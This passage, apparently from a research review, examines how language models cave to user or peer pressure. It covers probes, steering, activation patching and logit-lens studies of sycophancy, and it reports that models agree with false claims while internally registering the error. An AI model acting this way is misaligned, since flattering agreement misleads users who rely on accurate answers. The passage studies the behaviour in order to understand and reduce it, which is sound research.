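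Their validation protocol held out whole questions, because conversations about the same question are identical until the challenge. If one is used to compute the direction, the others are no longer a fair test. They also shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and reran the procedure to measure the scores it gives by chance. Before the main analysis, they set two conditions for a usable direction: an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions, and a score more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. As a positive control, they looked for a direction that certainly exists, the difference between prompts with and without a challenge.

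| AUROC on the full data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases used to find the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled labels, average | 0.504 | 0.487 |
| Shuffled labels, average plus two standard deviations | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Control direction, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model came close to 0.70, and Llama's score was within the range obtained with shuffled labels. Qwen's was slightly above that range, but it was the best of 28 layers. Lee found that choosing the best layer without a separate set of data inflated a probe's score by about 0.02. Correcting for that much inflation would put Qwen's score below the top of the shuffled-label range.

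The control shows that the procedure works, but a challenge adds a whole sentence to the prompt, which makes it much easier to detect than caving. The low thresholds are more informative because a direction with an AUROC of 0.65 would easily have passed the shuffled-label test. The study therefore rules out a moderately strong direction at this token, but not a weak one.

The result also applies only to very small models. In a separate paper by the same researchers, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, ablation modestly reduced caving in Qwen2.5-7B, so a usable direction may appear only in larger models.

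### Near-perfect probes and erratic steering

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, obtained a very different result with Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They asked the models questions from TruthfulQA, challenged the models' answers, and trained probes to distinguish caving from keeping a correct answer. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate, and one on an MLP's output was 97.3%.

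They then steered the models with the probes' weights. In the residual stream and the MLPs, stronger steering did not consistently reduce caving. Steering several MLP layers at once also produced text such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

Steering worked better in the attention heads. Genadi and colleagues probed every head separately and found that only a small group, mostly in the middle layers, predicted caving well. They steered those heads and compared the results with random directions and with a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly:

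| Intervention | Gemma: accuracy after challenge | Gemma: cave rate | Llama: accuracy after challenge | Llama: cave rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 40.7% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 53.6% | 34.4% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| Random, attention heads | 42.7% | 45.1% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Residual stream | 46.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 44.2% |
| MLP | 39.6% | 43.9% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| System prompt | 48.1% | 40.7% | 48.2% | 37.5% |

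Nearly all of the published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, steering the heads reduced caving in Gemma from 35 of 86 correct answers to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Llama, caving fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, a clear reduction.

The paper doesn't report corrections separately, but they can be calculated from the same counts. Gemma corrected 19 of 78 wrong answers without steering and 29 of 74 with it, so more than half of its gain in accuracy came from corrections. Llama corrected 20 of 79 without steering and 18 of 80 with it. Steering the heads therefore halved Llama's caving while barely reducing its corrections, whereas Lee's residual-stream vector suppressed both in Qwen3-4B. This is one small trial, but it is encouraging evidence that steering attention heads can be more specific than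 steering the residual stream.

The system prompt gave Llama almost the same accuracy after a challenge, partly because it also made the first answers more accurate. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the steering settings chosen for TruthfulQA lowered caving by only 1 to 8 points.

The heads that best predicted caving attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while other heads attended more evenly across the conversation. Since attention heads move information between tokens, steering them may weaken the objection's influence before it mixes with other information in the residual stream. The attention patterns alone don't prove this, but Genadi and colleagues note that earlier patching experiments also traced sycophancy to particular heads.

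### What the probe can already see

Capitulation is much easier to detect with a probe once the model has written its reply. A probe at the last token of the prompt has to predict whether the model will cave, while a probe at the end of the reply may only have to detect an apology or a changed answer.

Aamir and Bin Adil read the activations before the reply. Genadi and colleagues don't state which token they used, but their probes probably had access to the reply. In the example from their dataset, two conversations have the same question and challenge, but in one the assistant gives in, and in the other it keeps its answer. The text before the reply is identical, so the activations are too, and no probe could tell the conversations apart until the reply begins.

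Genadi and colleagues measured the 99.6% accuracy on validation data, so overfitting of the kind seen in the pilot is a less likely explanation for it. However, they do not describe a split by question or a shuffled-label test. A split by question matters if the data can contain both versions of a conversation.

Other studies fit the same pattern. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, probed the token that closes the model's reply and got AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In reasoning models, *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) detected sycophantic sentences within the written reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 74–85%, where guessing would score 50%. These sentences tended to occur in the first 5–15% of the reasoning, so a probe may be able to warn of sycophancy well before the final answer.

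Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, probed Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the prompt and the end of the reply, though for a different failure. The model sometimes answered a medical question wrongly after long reasoning, although it answered correctly in most other attempts. A probe identified these errors with 71.6% accuracy at the end of the reply and 54.4% at the end of the prompt. These figures overstate the difference between the two positions, because always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7% in the first test and about 50% in the second. With both classes weighted equally, the end-of-reply probe scored 62.3%.

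Lee could partly predict caving from Qwen3-4B's state before the model gave its first answer. The model's confidence in that answer, measured by its probability, gave an AUROC of 0.75 with short replies and 0.80 with long ones. Adding a probe raised these to 0.80 and 0.84. OLMo-2 7B showed a similar gain in one run and none in a smaller one. The probe alone never clearly beat confidence.

At this early stage, one can therefore predict mostly how sure the model is. Comparing caved and held cases within a question removes this information because all four challenges follow the same first answer. Aamir and Bin Adil also tried a direction computed by comparing cases across questions, which could have used differences in confidence, but its AUROC was only 0.56 in Qwen and 0.58 in Llama. Model size probably explains part of the remaining gap.

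A confidence signal would make a poor steering vector against caving. Raising confidence would protect wrong answers from correction along with right ones.

### Reading a behaviour without controlling it

A probe's position explains why some probes score higher than others, but not why a good probe steers badly. One reason is that probe weights and mean differences can point in different directions. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is s + n and the second is n, where s is +1 for caving and −1 for holding, and n is unrelated noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the noise and recovers s perfectly, while the mean difference between caving and holding activations is (2, 0).

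Subtracting (2, 0) from a caved activation changes s from +1 to −1 and leaves the noise unchanged. Subtracting (1, −1) lowers the probe's output by the same amount, so the probe now indicates that the model will hold its answer. But this moves the first coordinate only half as far and changes the second unnecessarily. Genadi and colleagues steered with probe weights, so their erratic results in the residual stream don't show that a mean-difference vector would have failed there.

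Baez and colleagues did use mean differences, taken at the end of the reply, and steering with these vectors changed behaviour. In Llama, it changed the rate of giving in by 22 points when the user repeated a false claim and by 59 points when the user pressed an opinion. A direction found in finished replies can therefore influence new replies.

The medical errors were harder to correct. Liu tried 29 configurations of fixed steering on 1,273 questions, using both mean differences and probe weights, and none changed accuracy noticeably. The same code could steer refusal, so a programming error probably doesn't explain this. The strength of the probe's signal on a question also had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the effect of steering on it.

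About 88% of the vector for these errors lay along a direction that separates wrong answers from right ones in general, and steering with that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the mean difference between the classes with a linear erasure method lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions did not lower it. Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with the computation of the answer. If caving has a similar structure, its vector could be easy to read but still harmful to subtract. The probe could still help decide which answers to withhold, with an AUROC of 0.61 on new questions.

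Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation, on 12 tasks and six models. The vectors often worked even when the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into token scores, could not recover the correct output at any layer. More powerful probes recovered some, but not all, of the missing information.

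Aamir and Bin Adil had decided in advance to try ablation only if the probe passed, so they never steered the two small models. Their result does not prove that steering would fail. But a direction that barely separates cases where the model caved from cases where it held its answer on new questions may be mostly noise, in which case steering with it would be little better than steering in a random direction.

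### One pressure direction or several

If all social pressure acted through one direction, a single steering vector might reduce capitulation to both users and groups. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, argue that sycophancy and conformity share a "compliance subspace". Across 15 models, how often a model yielded to an authoritative user explained 31% of the variance in how often it yielded to three agreeing agents. In the three models whose activations they plotted, pressure from a user and pressure from a group moved activations in roughly the same direction, compared with no pressure.

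The plots are weak evidence for shared compliance. They compare prompts with and without pressure, whether or not the model yields, much like the positive control that Aamir and Bin Adil used. In that control, the directions for the four kinds of challenge were also similar, with cosine similarities of 0.64 to 0.88, and prompt length and format accounted for much of the overlap. The angles in the plots were acute, but two random directions in a plane form an acute angle half the time.

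Zhang and Chen also predict compliance from two signals, with 73–90% accuracy. The social signal S is the rise in the wrong answer's logit under pressure, and the resistance I is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's without pressure. Subtracting one from the other gives

S − I = logit(wrong answer, with pressure) − logit(right answer, without pressure)

If pressure hardly affects the right answer's logit, S > I just means that the wrong answer now has the higher logit. The prediction's success therefore follows largely from the definitions and reveals little about the mechanism.

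A high cosine similarity between two directions can be misleading even when they are the right ones to compare. Lee withdrew a measurement of 0.785 between the directions for caving and for correcting a wrong answer, which had suggested a common mechanism. Shuffled labels gave similarities of 0.6 to 0.9, and the sign could flip between two runs that differed only in their labels.

Two meaningless mean differences can have a cosine similarity far from zero because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If the standard deviation is 10 along one axis and 1 along another, the two differences might be (7, 1) and (5, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.94. If the second were (−5, 1), the similarity would be −0.94. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance does not solve this, because the coordinates of real activations are strongly correlated.

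A transfer test avoids this problem by training a probe on one behaviour and testing it on another. Lee trained a probe to separate corrected from uncorrected wrong answers, then used it to predict caving on right answers. In Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was 0.59–0.67 with short replies and 0.41–0.49 with long ones, so any shared signal depends on how much the model can write.

With the same kind of test, Baez and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the model. They compared factual sycophancy, where the model accepts a false claim, with opinion sycophancy, where it adopts the user's view:

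| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on factual, tested on opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained and tested on opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinion, tested on factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The steering results matched the probe results. In Gemma, the vector for either kind of sycophancy reduced both kinds, but in Llama each vector had much less effect on the other kind. Using two vectors with separate strengths in Llama reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% and factual sycophancy to 9%, compared with 14% and 11% for one combined vector. These results complement those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, and Buchan's dual-stance tests, in which the two had different geometry.

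Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by motive in *Gotta Catch them all*. They prompted Gemma 2 9B to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, in 948 situations. Probes identified the character perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a classifier that saw only the model's text was 57.8% accurate. The probes may just have detected the different instructions. They were still 96.7% accurate when the prompts assigned no character and instead used situations designed to elicit each motive, but the text of those prompts also differed between motives.

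The three modes shared a dominant direction and mostly used the same attention heads. Jain and colleagues added eight directions per mode to a neutral run, which reproduced 86–98% of the effect of the warm and approval-seeking characters and 40% of the effect of the conflict-avoiding character. Removing such directions had less than 7% of the effect of deleting the layer's whole activation. Deleting the whole activation is drastic, so even a small fraction of its effect might matter for behaviour. Still, the result suggests the model has other routes to the same output, which would help explain why a vector that induces sycophancy may not remove it.

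Conformity also appears to have more than one internal form. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked models to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. One pair of prompts varied whether the vote was public, and another varied whether the peers had seen the room. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activation differences for these two pairs had a negative cosine similarity up to about layer 25 and became similar only in the last five layers. The prompts in each pair differ by one sentence, so the activation differences may reflect the wording as well as the motive for conforming.

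The two small models also responded differently to the four challenges in the trivia experiment. Qwen caved on 49.7% of questions after bare doubt and 37.7% after the user expressed distress, while Llama caved on 37.8% and 52.4%, respectively. A vector averaged over all four challenges may therefore represent a different mixture in each model.

### Pressure without a speaker

Some apparent conformity may not be social. A prompt that reports other agents' support for a wrong answer also repeats that answer, and Hu and Qu (2026) separated the attribution from the repetition in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from seven datasets, read a short inserted text and answered again. In the main condition, the text repeated "The answer is B" six times without indicating who was speaking. B stood for the wrong option that the model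 had rated most likely.

| Inserted text | Cave rate |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer from named peers, in conversation | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The effect was large even without a named speaker, and adding a plain speaker label reduced it slightly. It persisted when Hu and Qu paraphrased the lines or hid the answer options. A correct answer without a speaker also repaired 63.1% of wrong answers. In a smaller test, calling the lines an unrelated random string cut the cave rate from 97% to 52%, so the models seem to treat a bare assertion partly as evidence.

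The experiment measured only behaviour, but it is relevant to the choice of contrast pairs. If a researcher compares prompts with and without an expert panel's wrong answer, the vector will mix the effect of the experts with that of the repeated answer. Comparing the same assertion with and without the experts would isolate the experts' effect. But even if steering with that vector removed this effect completely, the cave rate would fall only from 79.4% to 66.5%.

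*Not One Belief* (2026) found that the challenge "I think that's wrong", which names no answer, made answers unstable without moving them towards any particular alternative. Stating an answer moved the model towards it, whether or not the user also said that the model was wrong. When Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B corrected a mistake after the user stated the correct answer, they copied the user's words exactly in 70–91% of cases. As in the earlier example of an overwritten answer, subtracting a mean-difference vector cannot undo this copying once it has happened.

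## Causal tracing of how pressure changes the answer

A probe can predict that a model will give in to pressure without showing why. To find the cause, researchers change the activations one layer at a time and record the effect on the answer. The depth at which pressure replaces the right answer matters for steering, because a fixed vector added after that point can't restore it.

### Two tools and one example question

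Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, explain their methods with a question about the one thing Kant considered good without qualification. The options are (A) right action, (B) good consequences, (C) happiness and (D) a good will. In what they call the clean run, the prompt contains only the question, and Llama 3.1 8B answers D. It answers A in the pressured run, where three other models argue for A. Both prompts end with "The correct answer is (", so the next token has to be the answer letter.

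The logit lens estimates which answer the model favours partway through the network. It takes the conversion into token scores that normally follows the last layer and applies it after an earlier layer l:

scores at layer l = W · normalise(h_l)

Here h_l is the residual stream at the last token and W is the model's output matrix. In the pressured run on the Kant question, A first overtakes D at layer 17.

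The lens detects only information that is already in the form W uses. An earlier layer may hold the same information along other directions. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a tuned lens, which first applies a linear correction learned separately for each layer. Both lenses only read activations, so neither can show what causes the answer.

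Activation patching can. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the residual stream at the last token after each layer.
2. Run it on the pressured prompt, but at layer l replace the residual stream at the last token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the probability of the right answer.
4. Repeat this for other layers and questions.

The share of the lost probability that the patch restores is

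(P_patched − P_pressured) / (P_clean − P_pressured)

If the probability of D is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the pressured run and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the lost probability.

A patch in the first few layers usually does nothing, because attention heads in later layers can still attend to the other models' arguments earlier in the prompt. A patch after the last layer always restores the clean answer, since no later layer can change it. In the layers between, the effect of the patch grows from nothing to its full size, which shows where pressure reaches the last token.

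### What "late-layer override" means

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models MMLU questions with a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed a model's rate by at most 4.4 points.

Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. In the first ten layers, the model had no clear preference for any answer, with or without the user's opinion. The two conditions diverged between layers 16 and 19, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19. They also measured how much the opinion changed the lens's full distribution of token probabilities. The change was negligible through the middle layers, then rose sharply late in the network to a peak that they place near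 layer 23.

The paper describes the effect of pressure as two stages, first a shift in preference and then a deeper change in the model's representations. But both measures come from the logit lens, so the second doesn't give an independent view of the representations. Both would miss a change that the lens can't detect.

When the prompt contained the user's opinion, the model did not develop a strong preference for the right answer at any layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion stops this preference from forming. The measurements don't support calling the effect an "override", which suggests that the model first settles on the right answer and then drops it.

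Their patching experiment doesn't show that pressure acts late either. They patched Llama at layer 32, its last layer, where they again report the largest difference between the two conditions. Inserting the clean activation into the run with the opinion reduced agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. A patch this late should exchange the two outputs almost completely, whichever layer the pressure first affected.

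The figures fit that explanation. Suppose the model agreed with the user 47% of the time before the patch and the 36% is a fall in percentage points, so that it agreed 11% of the time afterward. By the earlier formula, (1 − accuracy)/3, a model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly would agree with the user this often even if it ignored the user's opinion.

"Late-layer override" is therefore a fair description of when the wrong preference becomes readable, but not of where the opinion starts to affect the computation.

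### Peer pressure acts in the middle layers

Kumarappan and Mujoo patched the same model at many depths. They used 400 humanities questions from MMLU on which the model, when asked alone, gave the right answer a probability above 0.8. The pressured prompt included short arguments for the same wrong answer, written by Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and ended by stating that all three agreed. This pressure lowered the average probability of the right answer by 0.764.

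| Layer patched | Gain in probability of the right answer | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | about 0 | about 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 or later | about 0.74 | 97% |

Nearly all of the effect therefore reaches the last token between layers 14 and 18. Later layers could attend to the peers' arguments again and undo the patch, but they hardly do.

Pressure changes the answer mostly through attention. Replacing only the attention output with its clean value raised the probability of the right answer by 0.230 at layer 14 and by 0.547 at layer 17. Replacing only the MLP output had no detectable effect at any layer in the range. This makes sense because only attention can move information from the peers' messages to the last token. The result was the same in Mistral 7B at the same layers, and it also held in Llama on 200 science and mathematics questions.

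Under pressure, the wrong answer replaces the right one in the model's activations. A probe trained on clean activations to read the right letter was only 18.75% accurate on the final layer of the pressured runs. If pressure had only added noise, accuracy should have fallen no lower than about 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also report how often the model "yields", meaning that its activation at layer 25 is closer to the average for the wrong answer being pushed than to the average for the right one. This measure doesn't depend on the answer the model prints. The model yielded on 75.8% of questions, which may be an underestimate because about a fifth of the peers' arguments accidentally supported the right answer. Without the affected questions, the rate was 85.2%.

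Most of the effect came from the claim of agreement. Three arguments from unnamed models produced a yield of 35.8%. Adding a closing line that all three perspectives agreed raised the yield to 81.0%, and naming the models did not raise it further. A mean-difference vector built from these prompts could therefore represent "everyone agrees" more strongly than the content of the arguments.

The tendency also predates training on human preferences. The researchers compared chat models from four families with their base models. The base models yielded at least as often as the chat models in 10 of 12 comparisons.

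### An average repair and a question-specific repair

Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried mean-difference steering at layer 25. They contrasted pressured runs with clean ones and subtracted the resulting vector at a strength of four. The probability of the pushed wrong answer fell by 32.5 points, but the probability of the right answer rose by only 10.5. The remaining 22 points went to the two other wrong options.

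If the 32.5 points had been split evenly among the three other options, the right answer would have gained 10.8 points. The vector therefore weakened the wrong answer roughly as it would if it carried no information about which answer was right.

Copying in the clean activation at the same layer raised the probability of the right answer by about 74 points. The layers after 25 can evidently still produce the right answer if they receive the right activation. The average vector lacks the part of the activation that differs from question to question, because that part averages out, as derived earlier. For example, the clean activation on the Kant question specifies D, while the mean difference over 400 questions does not specify any particular letter.

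This is the clearest evidence that a mean-difference vector can suppress the effect of pressure without restoring the answer, but it doesn't rule out that steering could work. Layer 25 is well after the layers where the peers' arguments take effect, and a vector added before layer 14 might prevent the arguments from having any effect. Kumarappan and Mujoo don't report testing this, nor do they report a random-direction control for the vector they used. A strength of four is also large, since a strength of one already removes the average difference.

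The question-specific repair isn't a practical remedy by itself, because getting the clean activation requires running the model without the peers' messages, and that run already produces the answer.

### Resetting features with a sparse autoencoder

A second intervention used a sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Engels and colleagues found circular features. It approximates an activation as a weighted sum:

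h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Each d is a vector from the learned dictionary, usually called a feature, and each f is its strength on the current input. The autoencoder that Kumarappan and Mujoo applied at layer 19 has 65,536 features and uses 91 of them at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. To test whether the feature matters, they set its strength to a chosen value, add the vectors up again and let the model continue.

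One feature that is active on ordinary humanities questions had an average strength of 2.39 in the clean runs and 1.23 under peer pressure. The researchers reset the 100 features that pressure had changed most to their clean averages, then repeated this with only features that had risen and with only features that had fallen. The table shows changes in percentage points on 50 questions, compared with passing the activation through the autoencoder without resetting anything:

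| Features reset | Pushed wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Those that rose under pressure | −2.3 | +0.3 |
| Those that fell under pressure | −15.6 | +1.8 |
| Both | −21.9 | +3.5 |

Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mainly suppresses features involved in normal reasoning and doesn't activate a separate circuit for sycophancy. The claim about suppression is plausible because seven of the nine reasoning features they checked responded selectively to short test prompts of the expected kind.

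The second half is harder to accept, because the answer changes before layer 19. Features that represent the peers' agreement may have caused that change at layers 14 to 18, in which case removing them at layer 19 would be too late to help. The interpretation of these features is also less certain, since only one of the four passed the same check.

The choice of reset values can explain the small gain for the right answer. The researchers reset each feature to its average over all clean questions, and this average, like the mean-difference vector, doesn't identify the right answer to a particular question. Resetting each feature to its clean value for the same question would be a fairer test of whether the suppressed features contain the right answer.

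### A threshold that depends on the message role

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled with a role. User messages come from the person, and assistant messages are normally the model's own earlier replies. Kumarappan and Mujoo placed the same peer arguments in one role or the other, and varied how many of four peers supported the wrong answer, with the rest arguing for the right one.

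| Wrong peers out of four | Yield, user role | Yield, assistant role |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 13% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 12.75% | 60.25% |
| 4 | 80.25% | 97.5% |

When the peers were in the user role, the model held its answer until all of them were wrong, but in the assistant role a majority of three was usually enough to make it yield. With six peers, the model yielded only 20% of the time to five wrong peers in the user role, compared with 56% for four in the assistant role. Patching localized the effect to layers 14 to 18 for both roles.

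This looks like an internal gate whose threshold depends on the role. Suppose that the peers produce 5 units of pressure in both roles, and that the model changes its answer above 4 units in the user role and above 2 in the assistant role. If the same steering vector subtracts 2 units in each role, 3 remain, so the model keeps its answer in the user role but still changes it in the assistant role.

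The gate is an interpretation of averages over many questions, and the threshold may be less sharp than it looks in the table. When the researchers removed the fixed opening "The correct answer is (" and recalibrated their measure, the user-role yields for two, three and four wrong peers were 24%, 36% and 68%. Going from four wrong peers to three also changes two things at once, because it breaks the unanimity and adds an argument for the right answer. Even one such dissenting peer can greatly reduce conformity.

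### When the "sycophancy" direction is an error signal

A model could agree with a false claim because it fails to detect the error, or it could detect the error and agree anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for evidence of the second possibility in 12 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey gave the model two tasks. In the first, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the second, the model labels a statement true or false, with no user opinion in the prompt. For each task, Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between false and true claims, then ranked the heads by that difference.

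The two tasks gave similar rankings of heads in every model. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for one task were also in the top 15 for the other, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the 12 models, 40–87% of the top heads were shared. The shared heads thus respond to false claims whether or not a user believes them.

Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on the true/false task barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads seem to help this model contradict a user, and other parts of the network can evidently still classify a plain statement as true or false.

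Pandey also computed a mean-difference vector for sycophancy, which is the average activation when the user's claim is wrong minus the average when it is right. Deleting this direction by projection ablation raised Gemma 2 27B's agreement with false claims from 10.5% to 100%, whereas deleting a direction that causes sycophancy should reduce it.

The contrast explains the result because the two sets of prompts differ in whether the user is wrong, not in whether the model gives in. Suppose that the activation along this direction is +1 for a false claim and −1 for a true one, and that the model objects only when the value is clearly positive. Projection ablation sets both values to 0, so the model agrees with every claim. In Gemma, one end of the direction promotes words such as "neither" and "none", and the other promotes "yup" and "agreed", which fits this account.

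Subtracting the vector would have been just as misguided, because it would make false claims look more like true ones. Aamir and Bin Adil computed the caving direction from a different contrast, between cases where the model caved and cases where it held its answer, and ablating that direction did reduce caving. A vector's effect depends on the contrast used to compute it, whatever the researcher calls it.

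Pandey's broader claim, that sycophantic models register the error, is less certain. The head measurements average over all prompts. Gemma 2 27B resisted almost 90% of the false claims without any intervention, so its error signal could come mostly from the prompts where it resisted. Qwen3-8B is better evidence, because it agreed with every false claim in the test and 25 of its top 34 heads were still the same for both tasks.

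However, silencing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered sycophancy by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. The model's accuracy on the true/false task was 50% before and after, which is no better than guessing if half of the statements are true. So the same kind of head can help one model resist pressure and lead another to agree.

The effect of these interventions also depends on model size. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the output of the 57 shared heads with their average had no clear effect on sycophancy, but ablating the direction throughout the network raised it by 10.5 points. Other heads in a large model may carry the same signal or compensate for the loss.

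### What training against sycophancy leaves in place

If training removed the shared heads' response to false claims, the signal should weaken as sycophancy falls. Pandey compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta made from the same base model with newer post-training. Pandey also trained two smaller models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. The preferred replies disagreed with users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right.

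| Model | Sycophancy before and after | Measure of the error signal | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, version 3.1 to 3.3 | 39% → 3.5% | Shared heads out of the top 72 | 57 → 51 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 28% → 2% | Probe AUROC | 0.844 → 0.836 |
| Gemma 2 2B, DPO | 52% → 28% | Probe AUROC | 0.674 → 0.648 |

The AUROC measures how well a probe trained on users' claims separates plain true and false statements. It hardly changed, and control training with shuffled preferences didn't change it either. The heads and their signal therefore remained even when sycophancy fell substantially.

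Pandey interprets this to mean that training masks the circuit without removing it. But the signal marks errors, and a model needs such a signal to disagree with a mistaken user. Successful training should therefore preserve the signal and make the model rely on it more.

The ablation results fit this more favourable reading. Deleting the direction raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3, as expected if the newer model's resistance depended more on the signal. Part of the difference may only reflect the starting rates, because sycophancy could rise by at most 61 points in Llama 3.1 and 96.5 points in Llama 3.3.

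In either case, the trained resistance depends on a signal that someone with access to the weights can delete. This also means that a steering vector built before the training might behave differently afterwards, even if the direction hasn't changed.

### Reconciling the middle and late layers

Wang and colleagues found that the wrong preference appears around layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and Kumarappan and Mujoo found that pressure acts at layers 14 to 18. The first study used one user's bare opinion, while the second used three arguments and a claim of agreement. The methods also differ, since the logit lens shows the layer where an answer becomes readable and patching at several depths shows the layer where the cause arrives.

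The lens can give very different depths even for the same kind of pressure. When Kumarappan and Mujoo had a single user insist on a wrong answer, that answer became visible at layer 27 on humanities questions and at layer 16 on calculation questions. In a patching test on 50 of the calculation questions, layers 14 to 18 accounted for about 90% of the effect.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated the two events in the same Llama model. They began with science questions that the model answered correctly until a user named a wrong option. They then made a third version of each prompt, which left out the user's opinion and swapped the labels of two options. For example, if the right answer, helium, moves from D to B, the model should change its answer to B even though no user has suggested it.

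Patching the original run into the version with swapped labels had no effect before layer 17, so the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 onwards. Patching it into the version with the user's opinion had an effect from about layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer, in a form that the logit lens couldn't detect. This explains both earlier findings, since the opinion enters in the middle layers and biases the retrieval of the answer, and the result becomes visible later.

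Late changes can still occur in some models. Pandey used the logit lens to compare cases where the model resisted a false claim with cases where it agreed. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap between them peaked at layer 19 of 26 and then fell by more than half before the output. In Mistral 7B, the gap fell similarly near the end of the network. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest at the final layer, so there was no sign that a late step had reversed an earlier judgement.

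The separation also helps in choosing attention heads. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used a form of patching to pick out the 64 heads with the largest effect on sycophantic output. Chen and colleagues point out that a head can have a large effect because it carries the user's opinion or because it writes whatever answer the model has chosen. They found heads that carry the opinion before layer 17 and heads that write the answer after it.

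Ablating a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama, with little loss of accuracy on prompts without an opinion. Eight of the top ten heads were the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

When the user only asked, "Are you sure?", without naming an answer, a separate set of heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted another one. A mean-difference vector that combines such challenges with stated opinions would average over two mechanisms. Jain and colleagues also found that one of their three kinds of sycophancy depended on identifiable attention heads, while the other two were more widely distributed.

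### Specificity and written reasoning

The heads that carry a wrong opinion may also carry a right one, so ablating them could block useful corrections. Testing accuracy only on prompts without an opinion would miss this loss. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested for it in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They found a very small set of weights that supports sycophancy in open models and set those weights to zero. Sycophancy fell and performance on standard benchmarks stayed largely intact, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

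Other remedies had the same problem. Shapira and colleagues tested system prompts against sycophancy on frontier and open models, and activation steering on the open models. When a remedy made a model adopt fewer of the user's claims, the model usually adopted fewer claims from trustworthy sources too. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones. So locating the mechanism precisely doesn't guarantee an intervention that reduces only caving, because the model may use the same mechanism to accept valid corrections.

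Most of the tracing experiments also examine a single token, often after an opening that forces the model to answer at once. Reasoning first can change the answer. Feng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B switched from a right answer to a user's suggestion 50.5% of the time when it answered directly, but 25.1% of the time when it reasoned first.

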